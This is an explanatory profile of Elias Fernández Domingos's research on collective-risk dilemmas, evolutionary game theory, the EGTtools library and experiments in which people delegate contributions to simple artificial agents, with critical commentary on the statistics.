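# Elias Fernández Domingos: game-theoretic models of AI regulation and AI races, and experiments on delegation to AI

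## The researcher, the collective-risk game and the evolutionary method

Elias Fernández Domingos is a postdoctoral researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) who studies cooperation using game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each person's best choice depends on what others choose. Much of his work is about when a group avoids a loss that would hit all its members, and what changes when people let a computer program choose for them. He runs experiments with volunteers who play for real money and builds mathematical models to explain what they do. He is also one of many coauthors of a series of game-theoretic models of AI companies, their regulators and their users.

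Elias Fernández Domingos trained as a telecommunications engineer at the University of Vigo in Spain and graduated in 2015, according to *Elias Fernández Domingos*, a page by the Artificial Intelligence Lab of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB). In December 2020 he completed a joint doctorate at Brussels and Vigo on coordinating human and agent behaviour under collective risk. Tom Lenaerts and Juan Burguillo supervised it and Jelena Grujić co-supervised it, according to VUB's *PhD Elias Fernández Domingos* (2020). In *The team*, Lenaerts lists him as a senior postdoctoral researcher who works with the computer scientist Ann Nowé on "Delegation to AI and Fairness". The Flemish research foundation FWO funds the post. His current project, which VUB dates from October 2024 to September 2027, aims to develop a theory of delegation and hybrid interactions. Delegation here means letting an artificial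 agent, chosen or programmed before a game, make all of a player's decisions in it. In a hybrid group, some players are people and others are artificial agents.

### The collective-risk dilemma

His experiments are based on the collective-risk game, which Manfred Milinski and colleagues designed in 2008 as a laboratory version of the climate problem. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a common account, and nobody gets a contribution back. If the account holds at least 120 units at the end, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise they lose it with a fixed probability, called the risk, which was 90% in the harshest version.

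Write $c_i$ for what player $i$ pays in over the whole game, $C$ for the group's total and $r$ for the risk. The player's expected payoff is

$$\pi_i = \begin{cases} 40 - c_i & \text{if } C \ge 120 \\ (1-r)(40 - c_i) & \text{if } C < 120 \end{cases}$$

The obvious fair arrangement is for each player to pay 20, half the endowment, which brings the account to exactly 120 and leaves each player with 20. If nobody pays, each player has 40 units at stake and can expect to keep 4 on average at 90% risk, or 20 at 50% risk. The fair arrangement therefore beats doing nothing only when the risk is above 50%. People seem to respond to this. About half of Milinski's groups reached the target at 90% risk, while groups generally failed when the risk was 50% or lower.

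Even at 90% risk, each player would rather the others paid. If five players pay 24 each, they reach the target of 120 and keep 16 apiece, while the sixth pays nothing and keeps 40. But if the other five pay only 20 each, the account holds 100, and a sixth player who gives nothing trades a sure 20 for an expected 4. Free riding is profitable only if someone else makes up the difference, so a player's best choice depends on what the others are likely to give. Once players expect nothing from one another, the group is stuck, because one player's whole endowment of 40 is far short of 120 and giving alone wastes money.

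Because the game has several rounds, players can wait for others to contribute. Suppose the account holds 118 units before the last round and each player has about 20 left. Any one of them could reach the target for the whole group by contributing 2 units, but each would prefer that someone else did it.

### An experiment with an uncertain deadline

Theoretical models predict that players who know the deadline will put off paying. Outside the laboratory, the deadline is often vague. In *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization* (2020), Fernández Domingos, Grujić and colleagues tested what happens when players do not know which round will be the last. They recruited 246 people, mostly students at the two Brussels universities, and divided them into 41 groups of six. The risk was 90%, and the instructions left out the climate story.

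One set of groups knew there would be ten rounds. Under low uncertainty, the computer rolled a virtual six-sided die after round 8 and every later round, and the game stopped on a 1 or a 2. Under high uncertainty, the rolls began after round 6, with a one-in-five chance of stopping each time. Both rules produce ten rounds on average (8 plus 2, and 6 plus 4). The researchers told the players this average and tested their understanding beforehand. One high-uncertainty game lasted 19 rounds.

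| Deadline | Groups | Groups that reached 120 | Players in successful groups who paid under 20 | Exactly 20 | Over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known, ten rounds | 12 | 8 (67%) | 9 | 21 | 18 |
| Low uncertainty | 14 | 9 (64%) | 13 | 17 | 24 |
| High uncertainty | 15 | 7 (47%) | 13 | 8 | 21 |

The observed success rate was lower under high uncertainty, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the preprint, Fernández Domingos and colleagues compared the three success rates with a chi-square test and got a P value of about 0.50, meaning that chance alone would produce differences at least this large about half the time. With only 12 to 15 groups per treatment, the test could easily have missed a real drop.

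What players did along the way changed more clearly. With a known deadline, groups paid in close to 12 units a round, the slowest steady pace that gets to 120, and the successful ones arrived only at the end. With an uncertain deadline they paid more in the first five rounds, and successful groups reached the target by about round 8. The burden also became less even. Among players in successful groups, the share who paid exactly 20 fell from 44% with a known deadline to 19% under high uncertainty, with more people on either side of the fair share. This is what the researchers mean by polarisation: some players carried the group and others coasted. (A fair total did not require a steady hand, incidentally. Only 11 of the 72 players with a known deadline paid 2 in every single round.)

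Players also began to react to one another. The researchers plotted each player's contribution against what the other five had given in the previous round. A rising line means that players reciprocated, giving more when others gave more, while a falling line means that they compensated by giving more when others gave less. With a known deadline, players tended slightly towards compensating, but the slope was not significant. When the deadline was uncertain, successful groups reciprocated, and failed groups did so less or not at all.

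Fernández Domingos and colleagues take this as a sign that reciprocity matters for success. That may be right, but they compared groups by outcome and didn't assign any group to reciprocate. If contributions happened to rise early in a group, it would both succeed and show players matching each other's contributions. The evidence that uncertainty changes behaviour is stronger because the researchers set that condition themselves. They also point out that all their players were university students in Brussels.

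### How strategies spread in a population

To explain the shift towards reciprocity, the team used evolutionary game theory, which models how strategies spread in a population. John Maynard Smith and George Price started the field more than fifty years ago to explain why animals hold back when they fight, as the overview *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recounts. In the social version of the theory, strategies spread because players copy those who do better, rather than through reproduction. Players don't have to work out the best strategy by reasoning, which makes the method attractive for describing ordinary people.

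The modeller first lists a few strategies, five for the timing experiment. Three ignore the other players and pay a fixed 0, 2 or 4 in every round. A compensator starts with 2, then pays 4 if the rest of the group gave little in the previous round and nothing if it gave much. A reciprocator also starts with 2 but then does the opposite, paying 4 if the other five gave at least 10 units in total and nothing otherwise. All five strategies stop paying once the account reaches the target. The model places them in a population of 50 players, draws random groups of six, and averages the payoff $f$ that each strategy earns.

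Then copying begins. At each step the model picks a player A at random, and A looks at another random player B. With $f_A$ and $f_B$ for their average payoffs, A takes over B's strategy with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta (f_B - f_A)}}$$

The intensity of selection, $\beta$, sets how strongly payoffs affect whether A copies B. At $\beta = 0$, A copies B with probability 0.5 whatever the payoffs. At very large $\beta$, A almost always copies B when B earns more and almost never when B earns less. If $\beta = 0.1$ and B earns 1 unit more than A, then $e^{-0.1}$ is about 0.905 and $p$ is $1/1.905$, or about 0.525. If B earns 1 unit less, $p$ is about 0.475. Payoffs can have very little effect in this kind of model. The published timing model uses $\beta = 0.004$, so a player copies someone who earns 20 units more only 52% of the time.

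Now and then a player ignores everyone and picks a strategy at random, which modellers call mutation. If mutations are rare, the population settles between one and the next: either the newcomer's strategy dies out or everybody ends up with it. The chance of the second outcome is the fixation probability. For a single mutant in a population of $Z$ players it is

$$\rho = \left(1 + \sum_{m=1}^{Z-1} \prod_{k=1}^{m} \frac{T^-(k)}{T^+(k)}\right)^{-1}$$

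where $T^+(k)$ and $T^-(k)$ are the chances that the mutant strategy gains or loses one follower when it has $k$ of them. Under the imitation rule each ratio $T^-/T^+$ works out to $e^{-\beta d}$, with $d$ for the mutant's payoff advantage at that point. To continue the example, suppose the advantage stays at 1 unit throughout, with $\beta = 0.1$ and 50 players. The mutant then takes over with probability 0.096. A mutant with no advantage at all would do so with probability 1/50, or 0.02, and one that earned 1 unit less with probability 0.0007. (In real games the advantage usually changes as the mutants multiply, which is why the formula needs the sum and the product.)

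The last step treats the population's history as a series of jumps from one uniform state to another, since the population nearly always holds a single strategy. The probability of a jump from strategy $i$ to strategy $j$ is the chance that the next mutant plays $j$ multiplied by its fixation probability. These jump probabilities determine the stationary distribution, which is the share of time the population spends in each state in the long run. With only the two strategies of the example, the population spends over 99% of its time with the better one, even though each act of copying favours it only slightly. Assuming rare mutation also greatly reduces the computation, because fifty players can divide themselves among five strategies in 316,251 ways, but only five of these are uniform states. The team checked the approximation against full simulations and found that it holds for a fairly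 wide range of mutation rates.

Applied to the timing game, the method produces results much like those from the laboratory. Contributing 2 units every round is a stable strategy only when the deadline is known. When the deadline is uncertain, the population cycles between strategies, rather like rock-paper-scissors, and reciprocators do best among the strategies that contribute. A likely reason is that six reciprocators together contribute 12 units in the first round and 24 in each later one, so they pass 120 in round 6, the earliest point at which a high-uncertainty game can stop. Six players who always contribute 2 need all ten rounds to reach 120. Players who always contribute 4 get there sooner, but they keep contributing when others give nothing.

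The team chose the five strategies after looking at the data, so the fit shows that copying and payoffs are enough to produce the pattern, but it is some way short of an independent prediction. One of the model's results also looks doubtful. In the model, group success stays roughly level as uncertainty grows, but in the preprint Fernández Domingos and colleagues count a population of steady 2-payers as certain to succeed. Under the game's rules, such a group has only 96 units in the account if play stops at round 8, which is below the target.

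For very large populations chance matters less, and a differential equation can replace the step-by-step copying. If $x_i$ is the share of players who use strategy $i$, the replicator equation is

$$\dot{x}_i = x_i \Big( f_i(x) - \sum_j x_j f_j(x) \Big)$$

The sum is the average payoff in the population, so a strategy grows when its payoff is above average and shrinks when it is below. Fernández Domingos, Santos and Lenaerts (2023), in *EGTtools*, illustrate this with a contest between aggressive "hawks" and peaceful "doves". Two hawks who meet get −0.5 each, a hawk who meets a dove gets 2, and doves always get 0. If hawks make up a share $x$ of the population, a hawk's average payoff is $-0.5x + 2(1-x)$, which equals the doves' zero at $x = 0.8$. Hawks spread when their share is below 80% and decline when it is above, so the population settles at that point. In a finite population of 100,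 the share of hawks keeps fluctuating around it.

### EGTtools

These calculations are tedious to program again for every new game, so Fernández Domingos wrote EGTtools, an open-source library for them. Given a game and a list of strategies, it finds the resting points of the replicator equation and checks whether they are stable. For finite populations, it computes fixation probabilities and stationary distributions. It also draws invasion diagrams, in which an arrow from one strategy to another means that a mutant of the second takes over with a probability above the neutral $1/Z$.

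The analytical methods in the EGTtools library are written in Python, the language most researchers in the field already use. When a game has too many possible states to solve exactly, the library estimates the answer from repeated random simulations. The simulation code is in C++, which runs much faster and can use several processors at once, but users still call it from Python (Fernández Domingos, 2020). In a test on the hawk–dove game, the simulated and exact results were almost identical. The 2023 version assumed that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else and did not support social networks, which Fernández Domingos and colleagues listed among its limitations.

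Saponara, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) use the library in *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* to study a game in which two players take turns choosing whether to end it and take the larger share of a pot, or to pass and let the pot double. A perfectly rational player takes the money at the first chance, but in the model that strategy never takes over. Players who think one step ahead, with errors that lean towards bigger rewards later, do much better, though how much better depends on $\beta$. At the values the team fitted to earlier laboratory data, with $\beta = 0.063$, no strategy is safe from invasion and the population keeps moving between several of them. Above about $\beta = 0.4$, in the same game with the same rate of reasoning errors, the players with this bias take over completely.

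## The 2022 experiment: delegating to agents and playing alongside them

In the timing experiment, people made every decision themselves. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues studied what happens when people leave the same game to artificial agents or play it alongside them. Each agent is a short fixed rule that sets the contribution for each round. It does not learn and is not a language model. The game had its usual rules and a 90% risk. The comparison groups were the twelve from the timing experiment that had known their deadline.

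In the first new treatment, 90 people each chose one of five agents and then watched it play for them. The agents followed the five strategies of the timing model. Three paid a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units a round, one compensated and one reciprocated. The researchers labelled the agents with letters to avoid hinting at which was fair, but participants saw each agent's full algorithm, according to the study's data page (2022).

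In the second treatment, 48 people programmed an agent by filling in five settings. They chose its first contribution, a threshold between 0 and 20, and how much it would contribute when the other five players' total in the previous round was below, equal to or above that threshold. These settings allow 891 different agents. (The article gives 810 because it counts ten possible thresholds instead of eleven.) If groups also did well with this much choice, the short menu could not explain why groups did well in the first treatment.

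In the third treatment, each group had three people and three agents. The researchers took these agents from groups that had succeeded in the second treatment, hoping the agents would encourage people to cooperate. Participants knew that some players were agents designed by humans, but not which ones.

### How the agents play

For example, a compensating agent and a reciprocating agent might both start with 2 units and have a threshold of 10, which is the total five players contribute if each pays 2. If the other five players paid 6 units in the last round, the compensating agent pays 4 and the reciprocating agent pays nothing. If they paid 14, the compensating agent pays nothing and the reciprocating agent pays 4. If they paid exactly 10, both agents pay 4.

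One free rider can make either kind of group fail. If five of these reciprocating agents play with an agent that never pays, the account receives 10 units in the first round. Each reciprocating agent then stops paying because the others have paid only 8, and the account stays at 10. Five compensating agents in the same position alternate between paying 20 units in total and paying nothing, and the account finishes at 110. If the sixth agent instead pays 2 every round, both groups succeed, the reciprocating one in round 6 and the compensating one only in round 10. Unlike an agent, which just follows its rule, a person who saw 110 units in the account before the last round could decide to pay more.

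### What the groups achieved

| Treatment | People | Groups | Groups that reached 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People play for themselves | 72 | 12 | 8 (66.7%) |
| Each person chooses an agent | 90 | 15 | 13 (87%) |
| Each person programs an agent | 48 | 8 | 7 (87.5%) |
| Three people and three agents | 48 | 16 | 11 (68.8%) |

(The numbers of people add up to 258, although the article gives a total of 246.)

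Fernández Domingos and colleagues conclude that delegation increases cooperation and group success. The counts point that way but are too small to establish it. The article's main text reports no significance test for group success, but the published counts are enough to run one. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives a two-sided P value of about 0.36 when comparing the human groups (8 successes in 12) with one delegation treatment (13 in 15). Pooling the two delegation treatments (20 in 23) lowers it to about 0.20, meaning that if delegation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this unlikely about one time in five. Two more successes among the human groups would have raised their success rate from 67% to 83%. An experiment would need roughly 70 groups per treatment to have an 80% chance of detecting a real rise from 67% to 87%.

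The pandemic stopped the team from running more sessions with programmed agents and hybrid groups. The participants were mainly university students aged 19 to 33, and the human groups had played as part of a different experiment, so differences between the sessions may also have affected the results. In a later experiment, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that delegation did not raise success (*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, 2025).

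In the first treatment, the most popular agents were the compensator and the one that always pays 2, according to the preprint, *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021). More people than the timing model predicted chose the reciprocator or the agent that always pays 4, and fewer chose the one that never pays. Most said afterwards that they had wanted to give the group the best chance of success. At 90% risk, though, a selfish player wants that too, so choosing a cooperative agent is weak evidence of generosity.

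Among the programmed agents, 31.3% always paid 2, about 41% compensated in some form, 10.4% reciprocated and 8.3% never paid. The large share of compensating agents doesn't fit the study's title well. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe compensation among the human players as mostly selfish, because a compensator is willing to let others pay and does no more than the target requires. They recommend that future work promote reciprocity instead.

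Payoffs also varied more in all three new treatments than among people playing for themselves. This can happen because a member of a successful group may end up with anything from all 40 units, if their agent never pays, to nothing, if it pays 4 in all ten rounds.

Most participants said they would rather play for themselves next time. Those who had programmed their agent were more likely to say they would delegate again than those who had picked one from the menu. The researchers suggest that programming an agent makes people trust it more, which is plausible, but they did not measure trust separately from this preference.

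### Commitment and the fear of betrayal

Fernández Domingos and colleagues offer two explanations for the higher success rate. One is that an agent works as a commitment device, meaning that it stops people from abandoning an earlier plan. A person who intends to contribute 2 units every round may hold back after seeing others contribute less, or may hope near the end that someone else will fill the gap. An agent that always contributes 2 units does so whatever the others do. The other explanation is betrayal aversion, which means that people dislike being cheated by another person and contribute less because they fear it. On this view, people feel that threat less when an agent plays for them.

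The human players' behavior fits both explanations. Most contributed 2 units in the first round, and that contribution became rarer as the game went on. But the experiment cannot separate the two explanations, because it did not measure fear and every participant who delegated was also committed. The innovation foundation Nesta, seemingly rightly, presents them as a question in its summary of the study.

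Both ideas draw on earlier work by Celso de Melo and colleagues. In *Social decisions and fairness change when people's interests are represented* (2018), de Melo, Marsella and Gratch asked 197 online participants to divide 20 lottery tickets with a stranger. Those who programmed an agent to make the offer gave away 7.22 tickets on average, compared with 6.39 for those who made it themselves (P = 0.043).

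In another of their experiments, 300 people responded to unfair offers of 2 or 3 tickets out of 20. People who responded directly accepted 60% of these offers, while those who programmed an agent accepted 45%. A third group, who had no agent but stated in advance which offers they would take, accepted 46%. Deciding ahead of time seems to make people stricter about fairness, whether or not an agent carries out the decision. The 2022 experiment had no condition in which people wrote down a plan without delegating it, so any effect it found may not be specific to agents.

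More concern for fairness does not always help people reach a common goal, either. When de Melo and colleagues had 96 people bargain with a stubborn opponent, 44% of those who negotiated directly reached a deal, compared with 23% of those who negotiated through an agent.

Their next study was closer to the collective-risk game because it set the private comfort of air conditioning against the common good of sparing the environment. The 1,225 volunteers programmed autonomous vehicles to behave more cooperatively than they did when driving themselves, according to the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The researchers concluded that programming made the short-term reward less salient. Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* reports that the effect persisted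 when participants could amend their choices, which counts against strict commitment as the whole explanation.

A third possibility is that delegation changes when people make mistakes. Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *Committing to the wrong artificial delegate in a collective-risk dilemma*, built an evolutionary model in which people who play directly can make a mistake in any round. People who delegate can only make one beforehand, by choosing the wrong ready-made agent or entering a wrong setting, and the agent then follows the flawed rule perfectly. The two ways of playing are identical if nobody makes mistakes. Otherwise, groups that use ready-made agents succeed more often than direct players as long as the error probability is below about 45%, and groups that program their agents do so below about 16%. Frequent mistakes during play help the strategy of never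 contributing to spread, which lowers the success rate.

Part of this advantage comes from how the model counts errors. At an error probability of 10%, someone who plays ten rounds has a 65% chance of making at least one error, someone who fills in the model's four settings has a 34% chance, and someone who picks a ready-made agent has a 10% chance. The comparison is still meaningful because a wrong agent can do damage in every round. The model also favours ready-made agents over programmable ones in the long run, whereas participants in the 2022 experiment were more willing to delegate again if they had programmed the agent.

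### People and agents in one group

The hybrid groups succeeded about as often as the human ones, and Fernández Domingos and colleagues acknowledge that their agents did not nudge people as they had hoped. But people in successful hybrid groups contributed 4 units more often after round 2 than people in successful human groups, and they also more often contributed nothing. Contributions came earlier and were less equal, somewhat as they had been when the deadline was uncertain.

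After the game, the researchers asked the people in these groups whether humans or agents had contributed more. In the five failed groups, 80% said humans had, although the agents had given 0.33% more. In the eleven successful groups, 48% said humans had, although the agents had given 8.48% more. Most participants could not tell which players were agents, so they were probably reporting what they expected of agents rather than what they had seen.

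Fernández Domingos and colleagues interpret this as a bias toward blaming agents for failure. A bias in that direction is believable, but the 80% is 12 of 15 people, and the two sides in their groups had contributed almost equally, so these people were only slightly wrong. Other experiments have found a bias against machines. In *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion*, de Melo and Terada (2019) found that people sort humans and machines into "us" and "them" and cooperate less with machines. The gap disappeared when the machine showed cooperative emotions, such as joy after both sides had cooperated.

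### When agents make up the shortfall

Why might good agents fail to improve a group? Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2024), in *The art of compensation*, explored one answer with a simpler version of the game. Six players decide once whether to pay a tenth of their endowment, and at least $M$ of them must pay to avoid the risk $r$. With the endowment set to 1 and $j$ players paying, someone who does not pay can expect

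$$\pi_D(j) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j \ge M \\ 1-r & \text{if } j < M \end{cases}$$

and someone who pays gets 0.1 less. Some of the six are agents that pay with a fixed probability $p$ and never change. The rest stand for humans, and they copy whoever does better, by the same imitation rule as in the timing model.

Paying is only worth it for someone whose contribution decides the outcome. Suppose the group needs three contributors and consists of three people and three agents. In the published equations the agents act in unison, so that either all three pay or none does. One person's contribution is then decisive only if the agents don't pay and both other people do. If a share $x$ of a large human population pays, this happens with probability $(1-p)x^2$, and paying is worthwhile when

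$$r(1-p)x^2 > 0.1$$

When the risk is 90% and the agents never pay, a person gains by paying only if more than a third of the people already pay. That share rises to 47% when the agents pay half the time, and to 75% when they pay 80% of the time ($p = 0.8$). Once the agents pay more than about 89% of the time, a person never gains by paying. The "compensation" in the title is that people make the effort when agents don't, and stop when the agents will probably do it for them.

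In the simulations, high-risk groups do well when the agents rarely contribute, because people step in, and again when the agents nearly always contribute. Groups succeed less often between these extremes, where people have already stopped contributing but the agents are not yet reliable enough to replace them.

With four agents and two people, the people in the model never contribute, whatever the risk. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that the people relax too much and that a little more effort from them would have helped, but their own equations imply that it would not, because the four agents act in unison. If the agents contribute, the target of three is already met, and if they don't, two people cannot reach it. If each agent instead contributed independently with a probability of 50%, exactly two would contribute 37.5% of the time, and one human contribution would then save the group.

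Whether agents help also depends on the comparison. The 2022 experiment replaced some people with agents and compared the hybrid group with a group of six humans. Another option is to add agents to a smaller human group and compare the result with that group alone. In the model, replacing people and adding agents both generally raise success when the risk is low, because people hardly contribute anyway. At high risk, adding agents to a group that could have reached the target by itself leaves success unchanged at best, but if the group was too small to reach the target, any agents that sometimes contribute are an improvement.

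Cooperative agents can also lead people to contribute more. In *The art of compensation*, the 2022 preprint of the model, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues found that adding many highly cooperative agents has this effect when five of the six players must contribute. The group then fails if even a few people hold back, and the agents bring the target within reach. When the group needs only one or three contributors, the same agents make people contribute less.

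There is little laboratory evidence for compensation so far. In the successful hybrid groups of the 2022 experiment, people gave only slightly less than the agents, and those agents reacted to the group over ten rounds instead of contributing with a fixed probability. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (2026) found a similar pattern in a two-player game with language models. People who knew they were playing with an AI cooperated less with agents that always cooperated than with other humans. They also cooperated less with selfish agents, but about as much with fair agents as with humans.

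## The 2025 experiment: reprogramming an agent after a first game

An agent commits its owner to a strategy only until the game ends. If people can then change the agent, those whose group failed might give up on the others. Inês Terrucha and colleagues tested this in their 2025 experiment by having people play the collective-risk game twice. Terrucha ran the experiment as part of her doctoral research, according to VUB. Fernández Domingos, the second author, contributed to the design, analysis and writing.

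The team recruited 460 people online and divided them into 115 groups of four. Each player started with 40 units, worth £4, and each group had ten rounds to collect 80. The risk was 50%, at which paying a fair share and paying nothing are equally good on average. Narrowly missing the target is much worse than either, because each player in a group that collects 78 has about 20 units left and can expect to keep only about 10.

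In some groups, members could pay 0, 2 or 4 units a round, and in others they could pay 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. In both versions, some people played for themselves and others programmed an agent. After the first game, the researchers announced a second one with the same group. Nobody had expected it, so nobody could have planned for it during the first. Everyone saw what the other members had earned. Those who had delegated also saw how the others had programmed their agents, and could reprogram their own.

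### Two strategies and a switch

The owner programs the agent by filling in a table, starting with the contribution for the first round. Strategy 1 then lists what to contribute for each possible average contribution of the other three players in the previous round, rounded to the nearest available amount. The switch is a number between 0 and 120. When the account reaches it, the agent moves to Strategy 2, another list of the same kind. The table has eight settings when there are three possible contributions and twelve when there are five.

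For example, an owner might want an agent to contribute 2 at first, then match the others' average, and stop once the group reaches the target. To do this, the owner has to set the switch at 80 and fill Strategy 2 with zeros. An owner who overlooks this may end up with an agent that keeps contributing after the group has reached 80. The table also has no setting for the round number, so an owner can't tell the agent to contribute more as the game nears its end.

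Only 16 of the 284 people who delegated programmed an agent that would pay the same amount whatever the others did. But most agents paid at a nearly constant rate during the game, probably because the group average hardly changed, so they had little to react to.

### Higher contributions without more success

| First game | Groups | Groups that reached 80 |
|---|---|---|
| People play, three choices | 22 | 17 (77%) |
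| People play, five choices | 22 | 20 (91%) |
| Agents play, three choices | 27 | roughly three quarters |
| Agents play, five choices | 44 | about half |

With three choices, delegating groups paid in an average of 91.78 units in the first game and 79.85 in the second, both significantly more than groups playing for themselves (P = 0.006 and 0.024). These P values come from one-sided tests, which detect only a difference in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would roughly double them, leaving the second just under the usual limit of 0.05. The extra money did not bring more success.

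With five choices, delegating and non-delegating groups contributed similar amounts, but delegating groups reached the target far less often in both games (P = 0.001 for each). Across all groups in the first game, 42 of 71 delegating groups reached the target, compared with 37 of 44 non-delegating groups. Most of that gap comes from the groups with five choices.

Delegation led people to contribute in more rounds, whichever choices they had. It also made contributions within a group less equal. People playing for themselves often contributed more than 2 early on and less later. Few agents did this, and more agents than people contributed above 2 throughout.

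The two kinds of player also reacted differently to failure. People whose agents had been in a failed group raised their contributions in the second game, while those whose agents had succeeded lowered theirs. People playing for themselves contributed less on average either way, and their groups were less likely to succeed if they had already failed once (P = 0.024). Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate see a shortfall as a mistake rather than a betrayal, and conclude that delegation could sustain cooperation over many games.

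Two games are limited evidence for that, especially since only seven of the groups playing for themselves failed the first one. The delegators had also seen one another's programs, so they could tell a selfish plan from an unlucky one, and seeing the programs may have mattered more than delegation itself. Some of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since members of a failed group have often paid unusually little and tend to be closer to average the next time. With five choices, about half of the delegating groups still missed the target in the second game.

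### Accuracy and precision

Terrucha and colleagues explain the failures by distinguishing accuracy from precision. Groups are accurate if their totals are close to the target on average, and precise if their totals are close to one another. Suppose four delegating groups finish with 68, 76, 84 and 92 units. Their average is 80, but two of them fail, because one group's surplus cannot cover another's shortfall. Four groups that finish with 80, 80, 80 and 82 all succeed with almost the same average. Imprecise groups can protect themselves only by aiming well above 80, which wastes money whenever they reach the total they aimed for.

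People are more precise because they can correct themselves during the game. In a group with five choices, for example, three agents might pay 2 units a round and the fourth 1. The account then receives 7 units a round and ends at 70, short of the target of 80. Agents programmed to match the others don't react, because an average of 1.67 rounds up to 2. Four people would see 56 units after eight rounds, and could still reach the target by paying 3 each in the last two rounds.

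An agent that makes a new decision every round can still have this problem. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had five language models play the six-player game with a target of 120. The models did not play on behalf of people and received only the rules and the history of contributions. In groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, each agent contributed almost exactly 2 units per round, and the groups always reached the target. Qwen3-235B agents usually contributed 2 units per round for the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, so their groups typically fell about 10 units short and succeeded in only 2% of games.

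One such player can make an otherwise precise group miss the target. Groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Grok 4.20's groups always succeeded but spent too much, about 35 of the 40 units each player had. This behavior depends partly on the wording of the prompt. When Huynh and colleagues removed two hints about an equal split, Qwen's groups began to reach the target but contributed more than necessary.

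### One mistake before the game or several during it

The 2024 model by Terrucha and colleagues compares mistakes made during play with mistakes made beforehand. It has six players, a 90% risk and the five familiar strategies. The probability of a mistake is the same for every decision, whether about a round, a setting or the choice of a ready-made agent, because the team had no data to justify different rates.

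A small calculation shows why the timing matters. Suppose all six players intend to pay 2 units every round, which brings the account to exactly 120, and each decision goes wrong with a probability of 10%. If mistakes are as likely to raise the total as to lower it, the group succeeds with probability

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1 + P_0}{2}$$

where $P_0$ is the probability that the mistakes leave the total unchanged. People who play directly make 60 decisions between them. If a wrong contribution is equally likely to be 0 or 4, $P_0$ is about 0.17 and the group succeeds 58% of the time. People who pick ready-made agents make only six decisions. Half of the possible wrong picks are also harmless, because a compensator or a reciprocator pays 2 when everyone else does. This raises $P_0$ to about 0.75 and the success rate to about 88%.

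Mistakes also change which strategies spread. Without them, the model's population spends about a third of its time with each of three strategies: always paying 2, compensating and reciprocating. With even rare mistakes, the strategy of never paying spreads sharply among direct players and more slowly among delegators. If people in the model can choose, they mostly delegate as long as the error probability is below about 38% for ready-made agents or 9% for programmed ones.

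Groups that contribute more do not always succeed more often, either in the model or in the 2025 experiment. In the model, at error probabilities between about 18% and 45%, groups with ready-made agents pay in less than direct players but succeed more often. In the experiment, delegators with three choices paid in more without succeeding more often.

The model's prediction that delegation helps when mistakes are fairly rare does not match the 2025 results for five choices. One likely reason is that the model's strategies include no way to recognise and repair their own mistakes, whereas real players can look at the account and adjust. The experiment's agents also had eight or twelve settings instead of the model's four. At a 10% error rate, someone filling in that many settings has a 57% or 72% chance of making at least one mistake, about as high as in ten rounds of direct play. In the model,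 delegation also helps over a narrower range of error rates when groups are smaller.

### Why the two experiments differ

| | 2022 experiment | 2025 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Players per group | 6 | 4 |
| Risk | 90% | 50% |
| Possible contributions | 0, 2, 4 | 0, 2, 4 or 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Settings in a programmed agent | 5 | 8 or 12 |
| Participants | mostly students, in a laboratory | recruited online |

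In 2022, about 87% of delegating groups succeeded, compared with 67% of human groups. The contrast with 2025 may be partly due to chance. Seven of the eight groups with programmed agents succeeded in 2022, compared with 42 of 71 in 2025 (Fisher's exact test, P ≈ 0.15). The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes the 2022 increase over human groups as significant, but there were too few groups to support this.

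The people who played for themselves in 2025 were also unusually successful. Their success rate was 91%, which left very little room for delegation to improve it. Wang, Jusup and colleagues (2020) ran a similar game with a 50% risk among students in China, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*. Without communication, a little over half of their groups of three and about 10% of their groups of eleven reached the target.

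Terrucha and colleagues suggest that having five choices helped these players, because someone who wants to hold back can pay 1 instead of 0, which may provoke the others less. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because with the same three choices as in 2022, people playing for themselves still succeeded 77% of the time and delegation still brought no clear improvement.

Group size may also matter. Wang and colleagues found that larger groups have more trouble coordinating, so agents may have helped groups of six more than smaller groups. Terrucha and colleagues also suggest that a 90% risk makes people react more emotionally to free riders, in which case delegation would help by keeping those reactions out of the game. The design of the agents may also have made a difference. The ready-made agents of Fernández Domingos and colleagues stopped paying once the group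 reached the target, whereas owners in 2025 had to set this up themselves.

The 2025 experiment varied only the number of choices. Risk, group size, agent design and recruitment method all differed between the two studies, so their separate effects remain untested. A simple first test would be to run the 2025 game at both 50% and 90% risk, with everything else the same.

### Delegation and dishonesty

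Other research, however, found that people were less honest when they delegated to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, asked 597 people to report ten die rolls and paid them more for higher numbers. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest. That fell to about 75% among people who told a machine exactly what to report for each roll, and to about 50% among people who chose example data to train it.

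When people instead set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", only about 15% were honest. The researchers counted one of the dial's seven positions as honest, which lowers this figure, but their main findings held when they analysed the reported rolls. They argue that a vague instruction lets people profit from cheating without asking for it.

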